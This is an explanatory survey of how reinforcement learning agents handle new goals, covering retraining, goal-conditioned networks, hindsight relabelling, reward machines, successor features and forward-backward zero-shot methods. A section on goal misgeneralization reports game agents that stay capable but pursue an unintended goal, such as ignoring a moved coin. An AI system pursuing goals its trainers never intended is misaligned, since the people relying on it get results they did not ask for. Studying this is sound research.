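Direct tests of a new goal on an agent that has already learned a game are hard to find. One reason may be that the result is known in advance for a network like the DQN, which has no input for the goal and so plays exactly as before. Researchers could work out how well it meets the new goal from recordings of its old games. The PPO agents in HackAtari typically scored 301 on the original Frostbite, close to the target in one of Lake and colleagues' eleven goals, but they would have scored the same if the target had been 1,000.

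Researchers who change the reward therefore usually train the agent on the new one. In the undersea game Seaquest, Delfosse and colleagues had a language model write a reward function for rescuing divers instead of shooting enemies, and trained PPO agents on it. *Towards Adapting Reinforcement Learning Agents to New Tasks* (2024) tests retraining more directly in a smaller experiment. An agent learned a task with penalties at two exits, then trained again from its old weights after the penalties changed places. It quickly reached 100% success when the training alternated between expert demonstrations and the agent's own choices. Old weights can evidently be a good starting point for a related goal, but they still needed further training.

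Some changes to the reward don't change the goal. *AdaRL* (2021) reports experiments on Pong in which one group of reward functions had the form k × d / L, where d was a distance and L was half the length of the paddle. In training, k was between 0.1 and 0.8, and in testing it was 0.5 or 0.9. If that formula is the whole reward, changing k multiplies every value by the same amount and leaves the order of the actions unchanged, so the best policy for k = 0.8 is also the best for k = 0.9.

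The newest evidence doesn't isolate the effect of changing the goal either. In *JAXtari*, published in October 2026, Delfosse and colleagues tested PPO agents on altered versions of 15 games and found that they performed worse on most of them, even when the game became simpler. The software can also change the reward, but the overall result pools different kinds of alteration. The researchers warn that some alterations change the objective, and they recommend reporting those separately.

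### When the skills survive but the goal is wrong

Most of the agents that failed in HackAtari played badly. An agent can also keep playing skilfully after a change while pursuing something its trainers never wanted. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) presented the first experimental examples.

Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The game constantly generates new levels, so agents have to learn general skills and can't memorise a route. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents mostly ignored it and ran to the end, avoiding the obstacles as competently as before.

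This resembles the corridor, where the old values still favored moving right even though the reward was now on the left. But the table had no information about where the reward was, whereas the CoinRun agent's screen showed the coin. During training, running right had always earned the same reward as going to the coin, so training had not favored one behavior over the other.

Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent earns little reward in a new setting because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts this with capability misgeneralization, in which the agent becomes incompetent. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) is stricter because it requires that the system could have achieved the intended goal in the new setting. None of these definitions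 involves giving the agent a new goal. In the coin example, the reward for the coin stayed at 10 and only the coin's position changed.

Langosco and colleagues tell the two failures apart by calculating the probability that an agent is pursuing some goal rather than following a rule that serves no goal. In a small grid, one policy kept walking to the place where the target used to be, and the probability that it was pursuing a goal was 0.9999. For another policy, which got stuck when it started from a new place, the probability was 0.07. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, so they diagnose the failure in CoinRun by watching what the agents do.

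Sometimes training leaves the goal ambiguous. In one maze experiment, agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. They chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward was consistent with seeking either yellow things or lines, so the choice depended on which feature was easier for the network to use.

In another maze, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was nearly always useful. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to gather all the keys before opening the last chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler than the intended one or comes up more often.

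It may even be wrong to assume that a network has learned one goal. The CoinRun agents had a policy and a separate estimate of future reward, which PPO uses to train the policy. The estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and whether the coin was visible made no detectable difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, an agent following the estimate would have stayed beside it, but the agent ran straight through in all 114 cases where it got that far. The same training, with the same reward for coins, had produced a policy that went right and an estimate that favoured the wall.

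Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels made the agents far more likely to go for it in the test. This change corrects the goal the agent learns, but the agent still learns only one. Someone who wanted it to avoid the coin, or to stop halfway through the level, would have to train it again, even though it can already run, jump and dodge.

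## Giving the goal to the network as an input

A designer can avoid some of this retraining by giving the network the goal as an extra input. This works for goals that the input can describe and that resemble those the network was trained on.

### One value function for many goals

Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, extended the value function from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a, g), where g is the goal, as in Multitask Preplay. In their simplest version, a goal is a state to reach. Entering that state earns a reward of 1, and nothing else earns anything. The update is the one from Q-learning with g added:

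Q(s, a, g) ← Q(s, a, g) + α [r_g + γ_g max Q(s′, a′, g) − Q(s, a, g)].

Here r_g is the reward for the step under goal g. The discount γ_g has its usual value until the agent reaches g, when it drops to 0 so that later rewards don't count.

One step of experience can now teach the agent about every goal. Suppose the agent in the five-square corridor steps left from square 3 to square 2. If the goal is square 2, the step earns a reward of 1 at once. If the goal is square 1, the step is worth 0.9, because the goal is one more step away. If the goal is square 5, it is worth 0.729, because the agent has to turn round and take three more steps. An agent that has learned all these values moves left when someone enters a 1 as the goal and right when they enter a 5.

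A table needs separate entries for each goal, so it would have no learned values for a goal that wasn't used in training. A network can estimate those values if similar goals call for similar behaviour. Schaul and colleagues used one network to turn the state into a short list of numbers, φ(s), and another to turn the goal into a list of the same length, ψ(g). They calculated the value by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Similar goals get similar lists, so the network can estimate values for a new goal from what it has learned about similar ones.

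They tried this on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, where each goal was to eat one particular pellet and the input was the pellet's position on the screen. They trained the network on values for 29 pellets, then had it estimate values for five others. Its maps of the values looked much like those a separate program had learned directly for each pellet, although the researchers compared them only by eye.

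### Learning from failed attempts

An agent that earns a reward only at the goal learns nothing until it gets there. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a row of bits that the agent has to match to a target row by flipping one bit at a time. The agent receives −1 at every step until it succeeds. With 50 bits there are about 10¹⁵ possible rows, so an agent that flips bits at random will practically never receive any other reward.

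Their solution, hindsight relabelling, treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt at something else. A hockey player who misses the net on the right has still learned how to hit a net that stands further to the right. The program does the following:

1. It picks a goal g and makes an attempt at it.
2. It stores every step of the attempt, along with g and the reward under g.
3. It picks another goal g′ that the attempt did reach, such as its final state. It stores the same steps again with g′ in place of g, and recalculates the rewards.
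4. It trains the network on a random sample of the stored steps.

The relabelled steps are useful because the goal affects which actions the agent takes but not what those actions do. The method requires a learning rule, such as Q-learning, that can learn from actions the agent took while pursuing a different goal.

A DQN solved the puzzle up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it. Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a place beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none of them without it. The best version relabelled each step with four or eight states from later in the same attempt. Training on many goals was also faster than training on one, so Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend it even when only one goal matters. On a real robot,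 the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it with small errors added to its observations, it succeeded in all five.

The method also suits some Frostbite goals. If an agent aims for 300 points and ends on 240, the program can store that game as a successful attempt to score 240. After many games, the agent would have examples of how to reach a wide range of scores.

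Relabelling requires each goal to be a yes-or-no test on a state, and for any given state, the program must be able to find a goal that the state satisfies. Relabelling also teaches the agent only about goals it reaches. If the agent never completes an igloo, none of its games can be relabelled as a success at entering one.

### Learning which states follow which actions

The agent can also learn to reach goals without a reward function. In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) train a network to predict whether a given state is likely to come after a given action. They pair a state and action from stored experience with a later state from the same attempt, choosing near states more often than distant ones. They also pair the same state and action with a state from a random moment. The network learns to give pairs with later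 states a high score and pairs with random states a low one.

If training succeeds, the score is

f(s, a, g) = log [p(g | s, a) / p(g)].

The numerator is the probability of finding the agent in state g at some later time, with sooner times counting for more. The denominator is how common g is in the stored experience. Suppose g makes up 4% of that experience, and the numerator is 8% after a jump to the left and 2% after a jump to the right. The scores are log 2 and log ½, so an agent whose goal is g should jump left. Dividing by 4% doesn't change the choice because it affects both actions equally.

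Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the numerator is a value function for a reward equal to the chance of arriving at g on the next step, scaled by a constant. But this value function describes how the agent behaved while collecting data in pursuit of many different goals, and that behavior may be far from the best way to reach g. The program therefore alternates between learning the scores, improving the policy and collecting new experience.

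This method improves a great deal with larger networks. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, compared networks of different depths on ten simulated tasks from the benchmark in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024). Most networks in this field have between two and five layers. The scores below are the average number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near its goal:

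| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, easy pushing | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged body, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Four-legged body, hardest maze | 215 | 387 |
| Humanoid body, open ground | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid body, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

Performance often jumped at a particular depth. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked. With 256 layers, it learned to vault over a wall in one maze, and performance there was still rising at 1,024 layers. The deep networks beat five other goal-reaching methods, two of which used hindsight relabelling, on eight of the ten tasks. However, the largest relative gains are partly due to starting scores near zero. In the big maze, even the 64-layer humanoid spent only 6% of its time near the goal.

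Showing an agent the goal may also be easier than specifying it. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2026) describes an agent that practises on its own, choosing goals from the places it has visited least, and a network trained to infer the goal from a recording of behaviour. After a single demonstration, the agent infers the goal and pursues it without changing any weights. The network has to account for how hard different states are to reach, because a demonstrator may spend most of the time in places that are merely on the way. In tests on 2,000 demonstrations per environment, the method came closer to the expert's reward than two earlier methods that infer more general reward functions, and it nearly matched the expert with a simple robot arm.

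### Which Frostbite goals fit the input

All these methods work best when the goal is a state. Several of the eleven Frostbite goals fit that description, but others don't:

| Kind of goal | Frostbite goals | What the agent needs to be told |
|---|---|---|
| A state to reach | Finish near a target score; narrowly beat a friend; finish each level just before freezing; die quickly | The score, the time left or another property of the state |
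| A reward for each step | Get the lowest score; survive as long as possible; collect the most fish; reach the furthest level | How much each event is worth |
| A condition on the history | Touch every floe exactly once; find hidden surprises | What has already happened |
| Something outside the game | Teach a friend | What the pupil knows |

Some of these goals could go in more than one row. Beating a friend narrowly becomes a target score once the friend has finished. Dying quickly can be treated as a state to reach, since the discount already favours reaching it soon, or expressed as a reward for each step. Finishing as close as possible to 300 points doesn't quite fit a yes-or-no test, because scores of 290 and 20 would count equally as failures.

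The goals in the second row are to get as much or as little of something as possible. A player could turn "collect the most fish" into a state to reach, such as having 20 fish, if the state includes a count. But the player would have to know the maximum, because an agent told to reach 20 fish stops too early if 30 are possible. Wantlin and colleagues cite a 2026 result that any reward function can be converted into a goal to reach, but the conversion needs a larger state space, which they warn may be hard to design.

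A more direct solution is to let the input describe the reward function, which Schaul and colleagues' definition allows. The input could be a list of reward values, such as 1 for a fish and 0 for everything else. A program can recalculate the reward of any stored step using new values, so old experience remains useful. Recalculating rewards can't turn failures into successes as easily, though, because a game in which the player caught twelve fish doesn't show whether catching more was possible.

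Wantlin and colleagues offer some evidence that a richer description of states lets goals specify more than places to reach. They had their agent imitate experts that had learned to run forward, jump and flip. When goals could include the speed and rotation of the body, the agent imitated these experts better than the two earlier methods did.

### What a reward for each step cannot express

A reward function is Markov if the reward for a step depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The goal of touching every floe exactly once can't be expressed as a Markov reward, because a Markov reward function gives the same jump from the same state the same reward, whether or not the player has already visited the floe.

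Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward function. Under one of their definitions, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and the reward function must make these policies equally good and better than all others. In one example, an agent on a grid must keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is, and the state records only its position. There are four acceptable policies, one for each direction, and no Markov reward function makes exactly those four the best.

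A smaller example shows why. An agent passes through two states and has two actions, A and B, in each. The task is to use each action exactly once, so "A then B" and "B then A" are both acceptable. If "A then B" is optimal, A is a best choice in the first state and B in the second. If "B then A" is optimal too, both actions are equally good in both states, so "A then A" and "B then B" are also optimal. The reward is assigned to each step separately, so it can't require the two actions to match or differ.

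Abel and colleagues generated random tasks of this kind in small environments, and in nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no suitable reward function. They also found an efficient way to construct a suitable reward function or determine that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) gives exact conditions for when a reward function can express tasks in three other classes, including those that balance several objectives and those that depend on attitudes to risk.

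The result depends on what the state contains. If the grid agent's state also included its previous direction, a reward for repeating that direction would express the task. In practice, a designer has to work out how to give an agent the memory that a particular goal needs.

### Reward machines, temporal logic and programs

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) adds this memory with a small diagram of stages. A reward machine has a finite set of stages, with one as the start. It also has a rule for moving between stages when certain events happen, and a rule for the reward at each stage. A separate function detects the events in the game.

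Their main example is an agent that has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a stage that gives no reward. Picking up the coffee moves it to another stage, in which reaching the office earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. In either stage, stepping on a decoration ends the task with no reward. The agent sees both its location and the machine's stage, so it can treat arriving at the office with coffee differently from arriving without it.

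With this extra input, the reward is Markov again, and ordinary learning methods work. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) states that this holds only if the agent receives the machine's true stage. In Frostbite, that would require a program that can tell the floes apart as they drift. For twelve floes, the machine would also need 4,097 stages: one for each of the 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of floes the player might have touched, and one for failure.

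A reward machine can't count without limit, because it has finitely many stages. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) notes that it also always produces the same rewards for the same sequence of events, and proposes a version whose rewards can vary by chance.

Temporal logic expresses similar goals as formulas, using words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The coffee task becomes "eventually have coffee and after that eventually be at the office, and never step on a decoration". The floe task would need a clause for every floe, requiring the player to touch it at some point and never return after leaving it. A plain formula is either true or false of a game, while a reward machine can also give partial credit. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe work on translating such formulas into reward machines automatically, so a designer can write the goal as a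 formula and train the agent with a reward machine.

People's own goals can be more elaborate than this. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) mentions a man who set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park, a goal with the same structure as touching every floe. Davidson and colleagues asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom, then translated 98 of these games by hand into short programs. Each program specifies what the player should do, such as throwing a ball into a bin, and how to calculate the score. Some also specify how to arrange the room first or when the game ends. An interpreter turns each program into something like a reward machine and uses it to score recordings of people's play.

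Five kinds of part, such as holding an object, made up almost half of all the parts in the games' programs. But half of the 126 kinds appeared only once, and together these made up about one part in eight. An agent that had practised the common parts would therefore still meet unfamiliar ones fairly often. Some goals don't fit the format at all, and the researchers give doing well in school as an example.

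These formats provide a way to state a goal, but an agent also needs a policy for pursuing it. Davidson and colleagues used their programs to score play and invent new games, and left training agents on them to later work. An agent trained on one reward machine learns a policy for that machine. To switch to a different one without retraining, it would need to receive the machine or program as an input and to have practiced with many others.

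### Where the method breaks

A network that takes the goal as an input handles new goals much better when they lie between goals it was trained on than when they lie beyond them. Schaul and colleagues tested both cases in small grid worlds. A network trained on a random half of the possible goals in a room did usefully well on the other half. In a maze of four rooms, they trained a network only on goals in three of the rooms. For goals in the fourth room, its policy scored 24%, on a scale where random actions score 0% and the best policy scores 100%. It reached even that score partly because training had included starting points in the fourth room and the network represented goals and states in the same way.

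Deeper networks can reach goals further away than those they trained on. Wang and colleagues trained a four-legged agent only on goals within 3 units of its starting point, then tested it on goals up to 6 units away, around a wall. The 4-layer network reached only the nearest of the test goals, while the 64-layer network sometimes reached the furthest. The deeper network had evidently learned to join short journeys into longer ones. But it still depended on experience that covered the maze. When a shallow network collected the data, a deep network that learned from the same data did just as badly. Extra depth also helped little when the agent learned from a fixed set of recordings. Relevant experience was missing too in the maze experiments of Carvalho and colleagues, where a network with a goal input never reached the new object.

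The Frostbite target scores would probably cause the same problem. An agent that has practised targets from 100 to 1,000 points could plausibly reach 650 without having tried it. But it has also learned to stay out of the first igloo, because the 2,400 points for entering would overshoot every target it has practised. A target of 3,000 is hard to reach without entering the igloo, so raising the target that far would require the agent to do what it has learned to avoid.

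A new type of goal, such as touching every floe once, is even harder. The designer could add an input that records which floes the player has visited, but the network would need more training to learn how to use it.

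## Storing the consequences of actions separately from the reward

A network with a goal input can pursue only the kinds of goal its designer planned for. Another approach is to train the network to predict what will happen after each action, without learning how good that would be. When given a new goal, the agent combines the stored predictions with the new rewards to calculate the value of each action, with no further training.

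### Predicting what a policy will meet

Peter Dayan introduced this idea in 1993 as the successor representation. For one fixed policy, it is a table with an entry M(s, s⁺) for every pair of states. The entry is the expected number of future visits to s⁺ when the agent starts in s and follows the policy, with later visits discounted. To find the value of s, the agent multiplies each entry by the reward for that state and adds up the results:

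V(s) = Σ M(s, s⁺) r(s⁺).

The table of consequences depends on the environment and the policy. The reward is applied only at the end, so someone can change it without changing the table.

Frostbite has far too many states for such a table. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) replaced the states with a short list of features, φ, that describes each step. In Frostbite, the features might record whether the player caught a fish, stepped on a white floe or died. The reward for a step is then w·φ, the sum of the features after each is multiplied by its weight in the list w. The trading game of Hall-McMaster and colleagues had the same form, with gems as features and prices as weights.

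The successor features ψ(s, a) are the expected discounted totals of each feature after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The value of the action is

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w.

A network can learn ψ much as the DQN learns Q. Each feature takes the place of the reward, and the update uses the stored policy's next action instead of the best next action, which Q-learning uses. A designer who knows the reward function can supply the weights w. Otherwise, the agent can collect some examples of rewards and fit the weights to them.

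In the five-square corridor, two features are enough: "entered 1" and "entered 5". These are the successor features in square 3 for a policy that always steps right and one that always steps left:

| Stored policy | First action | Entered 1 | Entered 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Left | 0 | 0.729 |
| Always right | Right | 0 | 0.9 |
| Always left | Left | 0.9 | 0 |
| Always left | Right | 0.729 | 0 |

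For the original goal, w is (0, 1), and the always-right policy gives the same values as before, 0.729 for left and 0.9 for right. When the reward moves to square 1, w becomes (1, 0). If the agent has stored only the always-right policy, both actions in square 3 now have the value 0. These values are correct, because an agent that follows this policy after its first step ends up in square 5 either way, but they give it no reason to turn left. If the agent has also stored the always-left policy, the value of left is 0.9 and the value of right is 0.729, so it turns left without any training.

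With successor features, the agent can add up the rewards for the new goal instead of relying on Q-values learned for the old one. But each value is still calculated as if the agent will follow a stored policy afterwards, so the agent needs a stored policy that suits the new goal.

### Choosing across stored policies

Barreto and colleagues combine several stored policies using a rule they call generalized policy improvement. In each state, the agent calculates ψ(s, a)·w for every action under every stored policy, then takes the action with the highest value under any of them. It can therefore draw on different policies in different states.

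An agent that follows this rule provably does at least as well on the new goal as the best of its stored policies, provided the predictions are exact. If each predicted value may be wrong by up to ε, the agent's expected return falls short of that policy's by at most 2ε / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

The agent can also do better than every policy it has stored. Suppose the goal in the corridor is to keep the game going as long as possible, and the agent has stored only the always-right policy, with a feature that counts steps. From square 3, a step right leads to a game of two steps and a step left to a game of four, so the agent steps left. From square 2, a step left ends the game at once and a step right leads to a game of three steps, so it steps right. The agent moves between squares 2 and 3 forever, although the stored policy always ends the game.

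Playing to lose is harder. In the earlier example, action A led to a choice between 10 points and 0, and action B gave 4 points. If the agent has stored only a policy for winning, which takes the 10 after A, it still chooses B when points have a weight of −1, as it did with the old Q-values. It would choose A only if it had also stored a policy that takes the 0. The agent can achieve a new goal only if one of its stored policies leads towards it, or comes close enough that changing one action at a time is sufficient.

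A second theorem in the same article limits how much the agent can lose by relying on stored policies. When each of these is the best policy for some earlier list of weights wⱼ, the loss on a new list w is at most

(2 / (1 − γ)) × (φ_max × min ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε).

Here φ_max is the largest size the feature list can have, and min ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance from the new weights to the nearest old ones. The limit on the loss therefore shrinks as the agent stores policies for goals closer to the new one. The limit is too loose to be useful when the new goal is very different from the stored ones. If the corridor agent has only the always-right policy, the formula gives a limit of about 28, but the agent can lose at most 1.

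Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulated building with three kinds of object, and drew new rewards for the objects in each of 250 tasks. Their agent kept learning throughout, and its average score was more than twice that of a program that reused old policies in another way. That program scored about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. In a second test, a robot arm that trained on four targets also improved at reaching eight others. The features were the distances to all twelve targets, so the designers had described the test goals in advance, which makes this result less impressive.

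Checking a long list of policies takes time. According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, universal successor features replace the list with one network, ψ(s, a, w), which predicts the features that the best policy for reward weights w would encounter. The agent can then get a policy directly, but the network has to generalise from the reward weights it was trained on to new ones, just as a network that takes a goal as input has to generalise to new goals.

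### Forward-backward representations

Someone still has to choose the features. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) proposed learning them from the environment, along with a policy for every reward function the features can express.

Their method uses two networks. The forward network F(s, a, z) describes where action a leads from state s, and the backward network B(s⁺) describes how the agent can get to state s⁺. Each produces a list of d numbers. The task vector z, also of length d, stands for a goal and the policy that pursues it. That policy always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. When the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy for z, it has some expected number of discounted visits to s⁺. Training aims to make F(s, a, z)·B(s⁺) equal to that number divided by how common s⁺ is in the training data.

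The method works as follows:

1. The program collects steps from the environment, with no rewards attached. It can explore for itself or use existing recordings.
2. It picks a random z, a recorded step from s to s′, and an unrelated recorded state s⁺. It adjusts both networks so that the predicted visits to s⁺ from s match a new estimate: one visit if the agent is already there, plus the discounted prediction from s′. It repeats this for many steps and many values of z.
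3. When someone supplies a reward function, or examples of rewards, the program calculates r(s)B(s) for a sample of states from the same data. The average is the task vector z.
4. The agent acts by choosing the highest F(s, a, z)·z in each state. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

Step 3 works because the value of an action is the sum, over all states, of expected visits times reward. If the visits factor exactly into F and B, then F is the same in every term and can be taken out of the sum, leaving the average of r(s)B(s), which is z. So F(s, a, z)·z is the true value of taking action a in state s and then following the policy for z. That policy always takes the action with the highest such value, which makes it optimal.

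The task vector z can express more than a state to reach. A user sends the agent to one state by setting z to B of that state, and makes it avoid other states on the way by subtracting a multiple of B for each of them. A network trained only to reach single states has no input for specifying states to avoid.

### How many numbers a goal needs

The argument for optimality assumes that F and B are exact, which is possible only when d is large. In the corridor, d = 5 is enough if rewards depend only on the square, because z can list the reward for each square. For rewards that can depend on both state and action, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that d must be at least the number of state-action pairs. If d is smaller, the estimated values for some reward functions can be wrong by any amount. When states vary continuously,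 as a robot's joint angles do, no finite d is large enough.

This is consistent with Touati and Ollivier's results. They showed that the agent's loss is proportional to the error in F and B, and they handled navigation tasks with about 100 numbers. A list that short can serve many useful goals well, but not all of them, although the title of their article suggests otherwise.

During training, F both determines the policies and predicts where they lead, so each adjustment to F changes what it should predict. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach found no guarantee that this process converges. Their simpler version learns F and B for a single policy, the one that produced the data, and then picks the best first action for each new reward. It improved zero-shot performance by 24% on average across ten simulated domains.

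In the corridor, one policy can be enough. If the data come from random walking, a step left from square 3 has a value of 0.60 for the goal of entering square 1, and a step right has a value of 0.15. For the goal of entering square 5, the values are reversed. A random walker sometimes reaches either end, so its data help somewhat with both goals. But the simpler version improves the policy only once and is not guaranteed to find the best one. In the game with actions A and B, for example, random play after A earns 5 points on average, so a player trying to lose would still choose B, which earns 4.

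### What counts as zero-shot

This research is usually called zero-shot reinforcement learning. Under the definition in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, an agent trains in one environment without any information about its future goals. It then receives a reward function and must produce the best policy for it without further training, planning or "substantial computation". Only the reward may change, not the states, actions or rules.

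The framework bans planning as well as further training, because both can produce behaviour that the agent had not already learned. This makes the definition narrower than the everyday sense of doing a new task at the first attempt. For example, it excludes a person who works out during the game how to finish Frostbite on 300 points.

It is harder to define how much computation is substantial. The framework's strictest standard is instant extraction, which means that the computation needed to find a policy doesn't grow with the number of policies the agent has learned. Forward-backward representations meet this standard, but generalized policy improvement doesn't because the agent has to check every stored policy. Since the agent still only selects from what it already has, it is unclear under the framework whether such cases involve substantial computation.

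*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) defines a behavioural foundation model as an agent that trains on reward-free data from a fixed environment and can then immediately produce approximately optimal policies for a broad family of reward functions. Researchers have used these models to imitate demonstrations and control humanoid robots (*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, 2026). *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines them with meta-learning, which trains an agent to adapt.

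### Results with simulated bodies

A common test is ExORL, a collection of recordings of programs that controlled simulated bodies and explored without a task. A network learns from the recordings alone, and researchers then give it reward functions for tasks such as walking, running and jumping. Asadulaev and colleagues found that the ordinary forward-backward method averaged 592.5 out of 1,000 across 16 tasks. It scored 982 at making a two-legged walker spin and 125 at making a cheetah run.

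They suspected that the networks often contained a better policy than the one step 3 picked. Their method, ZOL, starts from the usual task vector and adjusts it to raise an estimate of the reward, without changing any of the networks. The average rose to 627.2, and the cheetah's running score to 190. However, they tuned the search settings separately for each task. With the same settings for all 16 tasks, the averages were only about 594 to 596, so most of the improvement seems to come from that tuning. ZOL also belongs in the framework's grey area, because it searches among learned policies after it is given the goal.

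The humanoid tests are more demanding. In them, 358 numbers describe the simulated body's state and 69 specify each action. The model had trained with recordings of human movement. Asadulaev and colleagues tested it on 45 tasks, such as crawling, doing a headstand and raising one arm higher than the other. ZOL raised the score on 31 tasks and lowered it on 14. On one arm-raising task the score rose from 43 to 241, while on one version of the splits it fell from 132 to 53. The average score rose by only about 3%, from 164 to 169, and most of that increase came from the one arm-raising task.

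In October 2026, Tu, Chiang and colleagues tested ZOL again on nine navigation and manipulation tasks in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*. On average, ZOL succeeded 40.2% of the time, the ordinary forward-backward method 40.8%, and their own method, BLS, 44.8%. BLS also improved results on 42 of the 45 humanoid tasks. Success varied widely between tasks. The ordinary method succeeded 77.5% of the time at steering a four-legged body through a medium-sized maze, but only 1.9% of the time at arranging two cubes.

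Tu and colleagues also compared BLS with a goal-conditioned network, which receives the goal directly, using the same type of learned features for both. BLS succeeded 39.1% of the time and the goal-conditioned network 37.7%. On average, an agent that accepts any reward function can therefore reach goals about as well as one trained only to do that, although the goal-conditioned network was better at some of the manipulation tasks.

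### Rewards the features cannot express

An agent can't pursue a reward that its features don't capture. In a forward-backward representation, a reward function uncorrelated with the backward representation B gives a task vector of zero, so the agent acts as if there were no reward.

Designed features have the same problem. With features for fish, floes and completed igloos, an agent could pursue several of the eleven Frostbite goals, such as catching the most fish, if its stored policies were varied enough. It could not aim for exactly 300 points, because weights on these features can only make more of something better or worse. A feature for "the game ended on 300" would solve this, but the designer would have to think of it beforehand. Learned features could in principle cover every final score, provided the state includes the score. But Touati and Ollivier found that a short list of numbers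 tends to blur the rewards of neighbouring states, so an agent asked for 300 points might treat 290 as nearly as good.

When the features can express a reward only roughly, the quality of the estimate depends on how the program fits it. The usual method, least squares, finds the task vector that minimizes the average error over the data. If high rewards are rare, this vector may fit the many ordinary states well but the few high-reward ones badly. BLS therefore also pushes the estimated rewards of the best states above those of the others.

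Using more features can make matters worse. Tu and colleagues trained one type of representation on a maze, varying the number of features while keeping the number of reward examples fixed. Least squares succeeded 74.3% of the time with 50 features and 9.2% with 500. BLS stayed between 79% and 88% at every size they tested. The features also don't have to come from predicting visits. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) found that features learned by predicting the next state were competitive, as long as training kept them from all becoming alike.

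### Thin or lopsided data

A network trained on recordings can't learn where an action leads if nothing like it was recorded. Touati and Ollivier say their method doesn't solve exploration. If no recorded game of Frostbite includes a finished igloo, the networks have no basis for predicting how to enter one.

The source of the data makes a large difference. Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, trained the forward-backward method on recordings from several exploration programs. A four-legged body scored 671 with data from one program and 222 with data from another. They also compared the full recordings from the better program with a random sample of 100,000 steps:

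| Simulated body | Ordinary method, full data | BREEZE, full data | Ordinary method, 100,000 steps | BREEZE, 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 661 | 693 | 264 | 525 |
| Four-legged body | 671 | 725 | 176 | 474 |
| Robot arm | 32 | 84 | 7 | 36 |

BREEZE, their improved version, addresses an error in step 2, where the program predicts what happens after the action its current policy would take next. That action may never appear in the recordings, so nothing corrects the prediction. Because the policy picks whichever action looks best, it tends to favor actions whose predictions are too high. These errors led the ordinary method to often predict a negative number of visits to a state. BREEZE bases its value estimates on recorded actions, keeps the policy close to those actions, and uses more expressive networks.

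The table probably overstates how well both methods perform, because the full-data scores come from the best point in training, and finding that point requires testing on the tasks. BREEZE's advantage on small samples is still too large to dismiss, although it did slightly worse than the ordinary method with the four-legged body on a small sample from the other program.

Even a large dataset can mislead if it is concentrated in one place. Asadulaev and colleagues built a ring-shaped world in which most of the recorded states lay near the inner edge, and gave rewards for standing inside shapes such as a square or a cross. The ordinary task vector fitted the rewards near the inner edge but blurred the shapes elsewhere. ZOL recovered the shapes clearly with the same networks.

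### A fixed environment

All these methods can handle a change in the reward but not in the rules. Suppose someone builds a wall between squares 2 and 3 of the corridor. The stored always-left policy still gives a step left from square 3 a value of 0.9 for reaching square 1, so the agent keeps walking into the wall. No choice of w can correct this, because the error is in ψ. Players in the apartment study by Musial and colleagues had similar trouble when connections changed.

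Separating ψ from w still saves some work here, since the weights in w remain valid and only the predictions in ψ need to be relearned. But every stored policy that used to pass between the two squares now has wrong predictions, including for places far from the wall. The agent can't repair them by noting that one step has changed, because ψ holds only totals over whole journeys and doesn't record which steps they came from.

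## Planning toward a new goal with a learned model

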